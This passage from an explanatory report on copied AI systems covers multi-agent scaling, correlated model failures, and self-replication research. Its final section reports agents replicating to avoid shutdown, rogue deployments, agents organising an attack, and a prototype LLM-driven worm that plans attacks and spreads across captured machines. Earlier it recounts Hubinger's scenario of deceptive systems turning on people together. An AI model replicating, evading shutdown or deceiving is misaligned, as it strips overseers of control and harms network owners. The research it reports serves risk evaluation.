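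Small groups sometimes all settled on the same wrong country, while large ones more often split into two camps. In one game where the answer was France, a group of four lacked decisive evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru. Both flags have a white vertical stripe beside a red one, so a piece from that area fits either. The rules probably contributed to the split, because each agent remembered at most eight messages, which in a large group came from only a few members.

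How the group reached a decision also mattered. In one version, eight agents reported to a manager that saw no part of the flag. With the same eight agents, a GPT-5.4 manager was right 57% of the time and a GPT-4o manager 48%. In another version, every agent saw all the others' guesses, and better instructions on how to weigh them raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. When agents talked in pairs, however, the instructions that most strongly encouraged them to rely on one another led to worse results than more moderate instructions.

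Teams that mixed GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 beat teams of either model alone. The models were about equally accurate on their own but made different mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong guesses usually fitted the piece of flag it saw, while GPT-5.4's often did not. In web research, Kim and colleagues found less benefit from mixing models. Mixed teams with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated as equals scored 2 points higher, and most of that gain came from the stronger member. Mixing therefore seems to help when models are similarly able and make different mistakes, but adding a weaker model to a strong team can lower its performance.

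Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about deployed swarms from their game. The game does show that a group can perform worse as it grows, even when its members collectively have more evidence.

### Two million agents without a common task

Agents do not automatically work as a team when they are brought together. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment. The researchers added their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, and had them post problems with known answers.

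The first test was to post 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. No one replied to 98.4% of the posts. At least one comment contained the right answer for 0.19% of the questions, and the discussion as a whole reached it for 0.14%. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. On the 35 questions that attracted comments, the discussions reached the right answer three times, while the single models answered five and seven correctly.

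Li and colleagues then tried easier tasks. They posted school arithmetic problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Of 103 such posts, 93 got no outside reply, but 11 of the 12 agents that attempted a solution got it right. Finally, they asked agents to continue a sequence of numbers. Thirty-five of 50 posts got no reply, and only six of the 17 replies to the other 15 gave the right next number.

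The agents rarely tried to combine information, though they often could when they tried. Moltbook's members have different owners and no common task, so the result is little evidence of what 10,000 agents could do if one company instructed them to cooperate. It is evidence against the idea that intelligence will emerge just from putting enough agents in contact. Petter Holme objects to the same idea in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a reply to an essay by Evans and his colleagues. He offers no data of his own, but argues that human groups are also capable of collective stupidity, so an analogy with human society could support either prediction.

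### Training agents to cooperate

Many of these experiments used models trained to work alone. Until recently, programmers organised teams of agents mostly through written instructions. In Claude Research, for example, Anthropic's prompts specified which agent handled citations and how many agents to start. Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that developers would replace such fixed roles by training models to divide and coordinate work themselves.

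OpenAI has since moved in this direction. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the change through interviews with Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent reasoning at OpenAI. In June 2025, he compared AI systems to cavemen, because they worked alone and had no civilisation to draw on. He thought researchers had relied on methods that needed too much human guidance and would not scale. A slide from OpenAI's developer conference that year still showed agents in a strict hierarchy.

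Brown has since explained that OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to pursue goals together. He said cooperation was very difficult to train. Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. He said the models got better at cooperating mainly because they became more general and powerful, but did not explain what else OpenAI had changed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 organised themselves into teams without being instructed to.

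### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's most prominent use of a large team was in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

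OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It assigned groups of agents to every open Millennium problem and to some easier ones. Separate groups tried to prove and disprove the same claim. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

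OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them on. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

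The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 agents had worked throughout, each would have written about 13 million tokens, or 41 a second, and sent a message roughly every 20 minutes. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, and the Navier–Stokes share of that would be $6.5 million.

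The proof is probably sound. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the paper OpenAI published with it. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Lean also can't check whether the statement at the top of the file is the problem mathematicians meant, so people have to check that.

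On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper making the stronger claim that a singularity can form without any outside force. When Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* appeared, no one outside their team had reported checking the paper, and they had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

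Even if OpenAI's proof is correct, the run cannot show how much the number of agents contributed. OpenAI did not test the same model on the same problem with 100 or 1,000 agents. During the run it also changed the model, the prompts and the information the agents had, and any of these changes could explain the success. Training data might also have helped. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used Codex in their work on related problems. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was released, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

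Brown said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but the comparison was too expensive to run. He gave the multi-agent method less than 10% of the credit, because he thought the success came mainly from a very powerful model.

His judgement is compatible with a large gain in speed. At 41 tokens a second, one instance would take about a century to write 130 billion tokens. Much of that text was probably duplicated work or dead ends, so a single agent might have needed far less time. But even with a tenth as much text, the proof would have taken it about ten years.

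### Comparisons with newer models

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, compares groups of different sizes, which OpenAI's run did not. According to Understanding AI, the largest gain came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. On these tasks, then, the extra agents mostly made the work faster. The comparison is close to the experiment that Trammell of Epoch AI proposed for measuring limits on parallel research.

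In a paper by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, however, teams of agents scored higher on some benchmarks than single agents that had plenty of time and computing, and a team finished one task that the single agent did not. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. One reason may be that a model can keep only a limited amount of text in its working memory, while each team member has its own memory. Understanding AI cautions that the finding rests on a few examples.

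If this finding holds more widely, copying would create a new risk by this report's criterion wherever the task is dangerous. An evaluator who tested one instance, even many times, could conclude that a model could not do something that a team of its copies could. Evaluators would have to test teams and know how large a team an attacker could afford.

### Naam's ladder of returns

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in October 2026 that extra agents will contribute much less to AI progress than growth models assume. He accepts that they can solve many problems faster, but he thinks the gains shrink so quickly on harder problems that even a billion copies of today's AI models would struggle to make repeated breakthroughs.

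Naam arranges possible returns on a ladder. At the top, doubling the number of agents more than doubles their output. On the next rung, output exactly doubles, as it can with independent jobs. Below that are power laws, in which output grows as the number of agents raised to an exponent below 1. Doubling output then takes 2^(1/exponent) times as many agents:

| Exponent | Agents needed to double output |
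|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times |

Logarithmic returns are lower still, because each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount. If one agent scores 40 on a test and ten score 45, then 100 score 50 and a billion score 85. In the lowest category, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and the gains may stop. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams puts hard problems in these last two categories.

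Logarithmic returns would stop an intelligence explosion in the simple growth model. In the earlier example with r = 1.5, the doubling time fell from 12 months to 9.5 because twice as many researchers did twice as much work. If their output is instead proportional to the logarithm of their number, going from one million researchers to two million raises output by only 5%. The next improvement is still 1.59 times as hard to find, so the second doubling takes about 18 months and progress slows.

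This conclusion depends on treating a test score as a measure of research output, which is doubtful. A score cannot exceed 100%, so its curve has to flatten. In the example of repeated attempts, the share of tasks solved levels off at 50% even though every attempt is as good as the first. AI researchers, by contrast, can move on to a new question once they have answered the old one. Growth models require an estimate of how much sooner the next improvement arrives with more researchers, and a group's final score on a fixed set of problems doesn't provide it.

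Toby Ord's estimate, reported by Understanding AI, is closer to the kind of input the models require. He puts λ, the exponent on research effort, at 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for human teams. At those values, 100 agents would work 10 to 25 times as fast as one. That speedup is much larger than logarithmic returns would give, but λ is far below the 1.40 in Chan and colleagues' forecast. Whether a λ this low would prevent acceleration depends on how fast research gets harder.

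Naam's stronger point is that self-sustaining progress will probably require new concepts, and he doubts that parallel agents are nearly as good at finding those as they are at trying different settings for a training run. The Navier–Stokes proof may be a counterexample, though Brown attributes it more to the model than to the number of agents. Naam acknowledges that data are scarce and that returns may improve. His extrapolation to a billion agents goes far beyond any experiment, as do the forecasts he criticises.

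Training agents together is so new that returns might still improve. Results from GPT-4o or from models of 2025 may be as poor a guide to trained teams as early chatbots' arithmetic was to later reasoning models. But the pattern persists in newer models. The gains for Claude Opus 5.5 still shrank sharply after ten agents, and Ord's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is no better than for people. The blog Noahpinion's introduction to Naam's essay makes a different objection, that the limits of swarms may not matter much while the underlying models keep improving so quickly.

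### Why speed matters by itself

Several arguments about risk don't require a swarm to be cleverer than its members. Replacing office workers or sending fraudulent messages to a million people consists largely of independent jobs, which are near the top of Naam's ladder. On a joint task, a swarm's only advantage can be that it finishes sooner. Brown does not expect swarms to make AI research 100 times as fast any time soon, but he does not rule out a threefold gain. A year of research would then take four months, and governments would have a third as long to respond to the results.

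Similarly, suppose ten agents need 24 hours to break into a company's network. If Ord's range applied here, 100 agents would need about five to eight hours, and could finish before security staff arrived the next morning and noticed the attack. Retraining the model to cooperate less well might slow the attack, but the company could also monitor its network at night, and the AI developer could limit how many agents one customer can run.

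## Measurements of whether AI systems fail together

Copies of a model tend to repeat one another's mistakes, which limits what a team of them can achieve. If many hospitals or banks separately use one model, the chance of many failures at once may also rise steeply, even if the average number of failures stays the same. Researchers have looked for joint failures in exam answers, software, hiring and simulated markets. They usually find more than chance would produce, even among models from different companies, but almost all of the evidence comes from tests and simulations.

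### The same average, a different spread

Suppose 100 organisations each run an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. On average, one system fails per day, whether or not the failures are connected. The spread around that average depends on whether the failures are independent or all have one cause, such as a defect in a model that every organisation uses.

| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
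|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Ten or more fail on the same day | Once in 13 million days | Once in 100 days |
| All 100 fail on the same day | Effectively never | Once in 100 days |

The shared cause produces more days without failures, so it isn't worse in every respect. If each failure costs $1,000 and has no other effect, the expected cost is $1,000 a day with or without the shared cause. But a hospital whose system fails can send patients to a neighbouring hospital only if the neighbour's system still works, so a hundred simultaneous failures can do much more than a hundred times the harm of one.

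Most real cases lie between these extremes. Let σ² be the variance (a measure of spread) of one system's failures, N the number of systems, and ρ the average correlation between two systems, which is 0 if their failures are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The variance of the share of systems that fail is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding systems shrinks the first term but not the second, which Ross, So and colleagues (2026) call a risk floor in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. With a ρ of only 0.1, the share of failures among 100 systems varies as much as it would among about nine independent ones, and the share among a million systems varies as much as it would among ten. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) derive a similar floor for the most severe losses from agents that share a model. Their numbers are illustrative, so the paper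 shows that such a floor can exist, but not how high it is.

### Why everyone may choose the same system

Organisations can end up relying on the same system without anyone planning it. Writers call this a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop.

Suppose two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm's recruiters overlook 15% of good applicants, independently of the other firm's, so both firms overlook 2.25% of them. A new algorithm overlooks only 10%. When one firm adopts it, the share that both overlook falls to 1.5%. The second firm also gains by switching, because it too will overlook 10% instead of 15%, but the share that both overlook then rises to 10% because both firms overlook the same applicants.

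These numbers are made up, but the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved a general result of this kind in 2021. Each firm can gain by adopting the more accurate algorithm, yet the firms together can end up worse off than if they had kept their separate methods. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked whether shared algorithms lead every employer to reject the same applicants.

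In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated job markets using real CVs and job descriptions and 20 language models. In one simulation, up to 20 firms filled the same kind of job, and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interview. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, the figure was about 20%, so the models often agreed on whom to reject. Some of that agreement may be justified, since some applicants were a poor fit for the job.

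In a second simulation, firms had a fixed number of vacancies, with 60 applicants competing for 30 jobs, so monoculture affected who was hired more than how many. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because the favoured applicants received many offers and could choose. Monoculture also reduced the advantage of applying widely. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model.

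The firms did worst with a single randomly chosen model, as the theory predicts. They did best with the latest models from several companies. These models were more alike than randomly selected models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

### Shared wrong answers

The hiring results reflect a more general similarity between models. Kim, Garg and colleagues also examined answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most right answers. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

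Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

Such agreement also makes the common practice of using one model to grade another less reliable. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it checks will mark the wrong answer as right. In the leaderboard data, graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

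However, models can show high agreement without sharing a defect, because a multiple-choice question often has one tempting wrong answer that people might choose too. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied which differences between models predict that they will fail separately. They accounted for tempting wrong answers by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each one is.

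Tieman and Markou collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, then measured how well pairs of answers compressed together. If two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 bytes together, their distance is (150 − 100)/120, or 0.42. Texts that share more patterns have a smaller distance. They repeated the calculation with the bytes in random order to separate the effect of word and sentence patterns from that of letter frequencies.

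Finally, they tested the same models on ten benchmarks. Pairs whose writing had fewer patterns in common failed together less. The rank correlation between difference in writing patterns and joint failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but they could distinguish it from zero on only four. Agreement on wrong answers, corrected for chance, was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.086 among those with the most different. When they grouped pairs by the meaning of their answers instead, the figures were nearly the same, 0.141 and 0.139.

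Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models and found that answers from different models were, on average, 71% to 82% similar in meaning. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. Two answers about time will resemble each other even if one mentions a river and the other a thief. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with different ideas still exceeded the original study's similarity threshold of 0.8. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so the shared question does not explain all of the similarity. When they repeated the experiment with 15 newer models, 80.5% of answers still compared time to a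 river, but time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tested.

Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the effect is real, partly because nobody collected human answers for comparison. Neither study measured failures, and Tieman and Markou's results suggest that similarity of meaning predicts failures poorly.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers faced the problem of programs failing together long before language models existed. If several teams write the same program separately, a computer can run all the versions and accept the majority's output. The method works well if the versions fail on different inputs.

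John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, who did not communicate with one another, each wrote a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. In a million random tests, the programs failed together much more often than independent programs would have.

One explanation for shared failures, from Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, is that some tasks are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026) applies it to AI in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. A programmer introduces a flaw in 2% of easy tasks and 18% of hard ones, or 10% overall, and a reviewer misses flaws at the same rates. Multiplying the two averages gives an undetected flaw in 1% of tasks, but the true share is (0.02² + 0.18²)/2, or 1.64%, even though neither person influenced the other.

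Ghanem expects a larger excess if one model both writes and reviews the code, because the same training determines what is difficult in both roles. He calls this a hypothesis because nobody has measured it directly across writing, defending and attacking software.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with five AI coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed an initial screening. On 429 of a million random inputs, at least two of these programs failed, compared with an expected 115 if failures had been independent.

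Many of the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. The software has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Several programs calculated the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through them is enormous, but a much smaller one covers them. Tools from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

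Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But more than half of the single programs' failures came from one program, which almost any two others could outvote. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three members share.

### Acting alike in a market

Joint failures can do more damage when each system's action changes the situation for the others. Ross and colleagues studied this in simulated financial markets. They first gave seven models 64 descriptions of a market and asked what each model would buy or sell. They set aside the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the rest across models. The rest would include, for example, a shared tendency to sell too much after a run of falling prices.

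These remaining decisions were more alike among models that scored higher on general benchmarks. Coming from the same company made no statistically significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that two highly capable models from different companies are more correlated than two weaker ones from the same company.

The sample is small for that conclusion. Seven models form only 21 pairs, only three of which share a maker, so the study could easily have missed an effect of sharing a maker. Most of the models were also small, and the most capable was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The result on capability is stronger, and it agrees with the leaderboard data. Combining the models' decisions removed only about half of the variance, no matter how many models the combination included.

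Ross and colleagues then simulated trading in one asset whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Each simulation combined copies of one model with traders who bought and sold at random. As the share of AI traders grew, the price followed the true value more closely. Acting alike helped here because the models had good information and used it correctly.

In another simulation, every AI trader received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. The average pricing error in a market of only AI traders reached five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, down from 100% with neutral comments.

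The false comments also instructed the traders to use the lower value, so the simulation tested whether models follow bad advice as much as whether they reason alike. People who believed the same false report would make the same error, and the study had no human traders for comparison. It also never put different companies' models in one market, so it can't show whether mixing them would have been safer.

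### Using several providers

An organisation can buy from more than one AI company and compare the answers. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much this helps with software. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then took majority votes among five programs at a time. Voting raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt made little difference.

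The groups from a single model were still more reliable in absolute terms, at 94%. Good programs that fail together can outperform a varied group with weak members. The same trade-off appeared in the hiring simulation and in teams of agents where adding a weaker model lowered performance.

Voting looks worse still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. This comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because a user has to know in advance which model is best. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. If 15 models were each right on three quarters of questions and erred independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

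The studies disagree about whether better models will fail in more similar ways. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests, the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, the reverse of what the leaderboards and market scenarios showed. The studies' different measures may explain part of the disagreement, since a program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice question has wrong answers. Nobody has yet compared the same models on both kinds of test.

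Even so, mixing providers seems to help somewhat, though knowing that two systems come from different companies is weak evidence of how much. Ghanem points out that companies train on much of the same public text and sometimes build on the same base model. He recommends measuring joint failures for each pair of systems and repeating the measurement after every update. Conventional software checks and mathematical proofs are more independent because they don't rely on a language model's judgement, but they cover only the properties that someone has specified, and they can all pass when the specification is wrong.

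Using several providers also protects a customer against events that none of these studies measured, such as an outage or a faulty update at one company. One customer doing this cannot protect a whole market, though. If a hospital uses several providers while all its neighbours rely on one model, it will keep working when that model fails, but it will not have room for all the neighbours' patients. Copying creates a new risk in this case, because testing the model cannot show how many organisations depend on it, and many customers or a regulator would have to act to reduce that number.

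### Finding a fault once

A large advantage of a shared fault is that the developer can find it once and correct it everywhere. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 cases, and 100 organisations each handle 100 cases a day. If they all use the same model, the fault appears about once a day, and the developer can correct every copy after the first report. If they used 100 different systems, each with its own equally rare fault, an organisation would wait 100 days on average for its fault to appear, and developers would have to make 100 separate corrections.

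A uniform system is also easier to test. If one system passes 10,000 tests, its failure rate is very probably below 0.03%. If the same tests are split among 100 different systems, each gets 100, and passing them all shows only that a system's failure rate is very probably below about 3%.

Both advantages are greatest when a fault appears in one place before it appears in others. A fault that strikes every copy at once, perhaps because of a faulty update or a coordinated attack, gives no early warning. Correction also comes too late when the harm is irreversible, which is why Nagaraj and Lee favour limiting dependence on any one model beforehand. Corrections also do not reach people who run their own copy of an open-weight model and never install the new version.

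In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that he expected advanced AI systems to be so similar that either nearly all or nearly none would be aligned, meaning that they pursue what people want from them. In an extreme case he described, the first such system is deceptive and its developers miss this in training. Similar systems could then wait for a good opportunity and turn against people together, with no smaller failure beforehand for people to learn from.

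Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that AI systems would probably share algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. He thought alignment would depend heavily on that training. Shah also doubted that every deceptive system would be good at hiding its deception, or that badly aligned systems would all have the same goals. He still expected most systems to be similar in alignment, but his reason was that people would work to align them.

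Hubinger replied that fine-tuning would direct a general system to a task without changing its underlying aims. The studies of shared errors can't settle this disagreement, because choosing the same wrong exam answer is no evidence that two models would pursue the same goal.

### Real markets and hospitals

These experiments also differ greatly from the settings in which organisations use AI. Ross and colleagues' market had one asset, whose true value the traders could not change. In real markets, traders change their strategies after losses, firms limit what their software may buy, and trouble in one asset can spread to others. Ross and colleagues accept that such features could make the effect stronger or weaker. They also cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value. The crash shows that automated traders can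 fail together in a real market, but it involved no language models.

There is even less evidence about hospitals. Ross and colleagues describe how billing software in hospitals and auditing software at insurers might each develop shared errors, but they present no data. Results from test questions also leave out the doctor who might notice a wrong answer and the patient whose condition might reveal it. Doctors could catch many shared mistakes, or they could come to trust the model and repeat them.

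The tests also record which questions models get wrong, but not when the errors would occur. Suppose a model overlooks a rare drug interaction at 100 hospitals. Patients with that combination of drugs will arrive on different days, so the total harm could be large without any hospital being overwhelmed. But if a faulty update stops the same hospitals from sorting emergency patients one night, they will all need help at once. Both faults could look the same on a benchmark. To learn how common each kind is, researchers would need incident records from many hospitals, with the model used and the time of each failure.

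## Tests and models of AI systems that copy themselves

So far, people have decided when to start copies and have provided the hardware. In self-replication, an AI system, rather than a person, sets up more running copies of itself. Such copies could keep running after the developer wanted to stop them, so researchers have tested how much of the process current models can carry out. Several teams have reported complete replications since 2024, all in controlled settings that removed some of the obstacles. A further worry, based on a mathematical model published in October 2026, is that a large group of agents might keep growing where a small group of the same agents would die out.

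### What an agent would need

Self-replication has four requirements:

- a model to run, which means either the weights file or access to a paid service that runs the model;
- computing power, which the agent has to rent or take;
- a working set-up on that hardware, including the software that runs the model and gives it tools;
- survival, because a copy achieves little if somebody notices it and switches it off, or if the money for its server runs out.

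An open-weight model already meets the first requirement because its weights are public. An agent that runs on a company's private model would have to steal the weights or use someone's account. Copies that depend on an account stop running when the company closes it.

### Testing the steps separately

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks these abilities over more than two years. The Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses RepliBench, a set of 20 tests it published in 2025. One task requires a model to pass the identity checks that financial services require, and another requires it to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

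On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

A model that averages 60% on separate steps can have a much lower chance of completing them all. If replication had four stages and a model passed each one 60% of the time, independently, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. The models also did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto the hardware and keeping access to it, so they could do well on the early stages and still fail to replicate.

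The UK AI Security Institute also simplified the tasks and judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate. Both findings cover models released by October 2025, and newer models may be more capable.

### Claims of complete replication

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai had already made a much stronger claim in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They reported that agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B could replicate themselves, use replication to avoid being shut down, and produce a chain of copies. Neither model was among the most capable of the time. A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), presents the work as the first test of the whole replication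 process.

The Fudan claim and the Institute's caution are compatible. Both of Fudan's models have public weights, so the agents didn't need to steal them. An agent that can copy itself in a laboratory may also still be unable to pay for a server or keep a copy running for months.

Other researchers objected that the Fudan tests measured ability and provided little evidence about risk. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) that a high success rate at replication does not imply a high risk of it. An agent might copy itself whenever someone asks and never do so otherwise. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test designed to separate ability from risk. Agents managed a realistic online service under instructions that did not mention replication, so an agent had to decide for itself to make copies, for example because the service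 was overloaded.

Zhang and colleagues tested more than 20 agents under similar pressures and concluded that substantial replication risks were common. An operator often wants extra instances when a service is overloaded, so starting some may be appropriate. The researchers therefore measured how often, and how severely, replication got out of control. An agent that starts far too many copies in this setting may only be managing the service badly, so its behavior is weak evidence that it would try to escape its developer.

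AI systems have quickly become better at copying themselves. In a laboratory test by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, Claude Opus 4.6 replicated itself in 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for the older Claude Opus 4. These figures come from Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of reporting by TechCrunch. According to Albeu, researchers still see getting lasting access to servers and paying for them as major obstacles outside the laboratory.

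Those obstacles are smaller inside an AI company. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised replication may be more likely in a place already equipped to run powerful models. An agent there would not need to find suitable chips or install the software to use them.

METR introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023, according to the Longterm Wiki's copy of its 2024 analysis, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. The analysis considered how replicating agents might emerge and cause harm. According to PulseAugur's summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden groups of such agents. It nevertheless gave low priority to setting a specific test threshold for the threat, and chose to measure general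 autonomy and the ability to adapt instead. In 2026, METR asked whether AI systems could already start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains.

### A worm that plans its own attacks

A computer worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. The WannaCry worm disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017. Such worms exploit a fixed list of flaws, so people can stop them by patching those flaws.

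*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype worm that uses an open-weight language model to work out a separate attack on each machine, instead of relying on a fixed list of attacks. When the worm captures a machine with a powerful enough chip, it can run the model there and use it to direct copies on weaker machines. Because the model runs on captured machines, no AI company can stop the worm by withdrawing a service, and switching off one of those machines does not disable the rest.

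The researchers released the prototype worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines and left it alone for a week each time. On average, it placed working copies on 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copying reached seven generations. Three additional machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. Given public information about those flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

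Most individual attacks failed, but copies kept trying. In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance of completing an attack at about 37%. At that rate, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 75% of the time, though in practice repeated attempts failed on some machines.

The network also lacked many of the defenses that real networks have. Every machine had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit, so the experiment did not test whether the worm could find a few weak machines among many secure ones. No machine had antivirus software, an active firewall or a program to detect intruders, and no administrator was there to disconnect an infected machine.

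Guan and colleagues also gave the worm ready-made tools for copying itself, because the model often made mistakes when it tried to install everything on a new machine. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had captured. In the main runs, the model ran on the researchers' own chips for every copy. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. The experiments therefore demonstrated the parts of a self-sustaining worm, but the week-long runs did not depend on stolen computing power.

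Some of the limits made the worm weaker than a criminal's version might be. The researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding, and they used a 2025 model that fits on one chip. They attribute most failed attacks to errors in the model's code, and newer models may write better code.

The number of infected machines grew at a steady rate at first, then more slowly as the easier targets ran out. If every copy had produced new copies at a constant rate, growth would have accelerated. A network of 33 machines is too small to show whether growth would accelerate on the internet.

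Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat of self-replicating AI less novel than it seems. Computer worms have long been out of their makers' control, and network owners would fight an AI worm partly with familiar methods, such as isolating machines from one another. Fixing individual flaws would be less effective against an adaptive worm, because it could look for others.

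### Smaller models and cheaper devices

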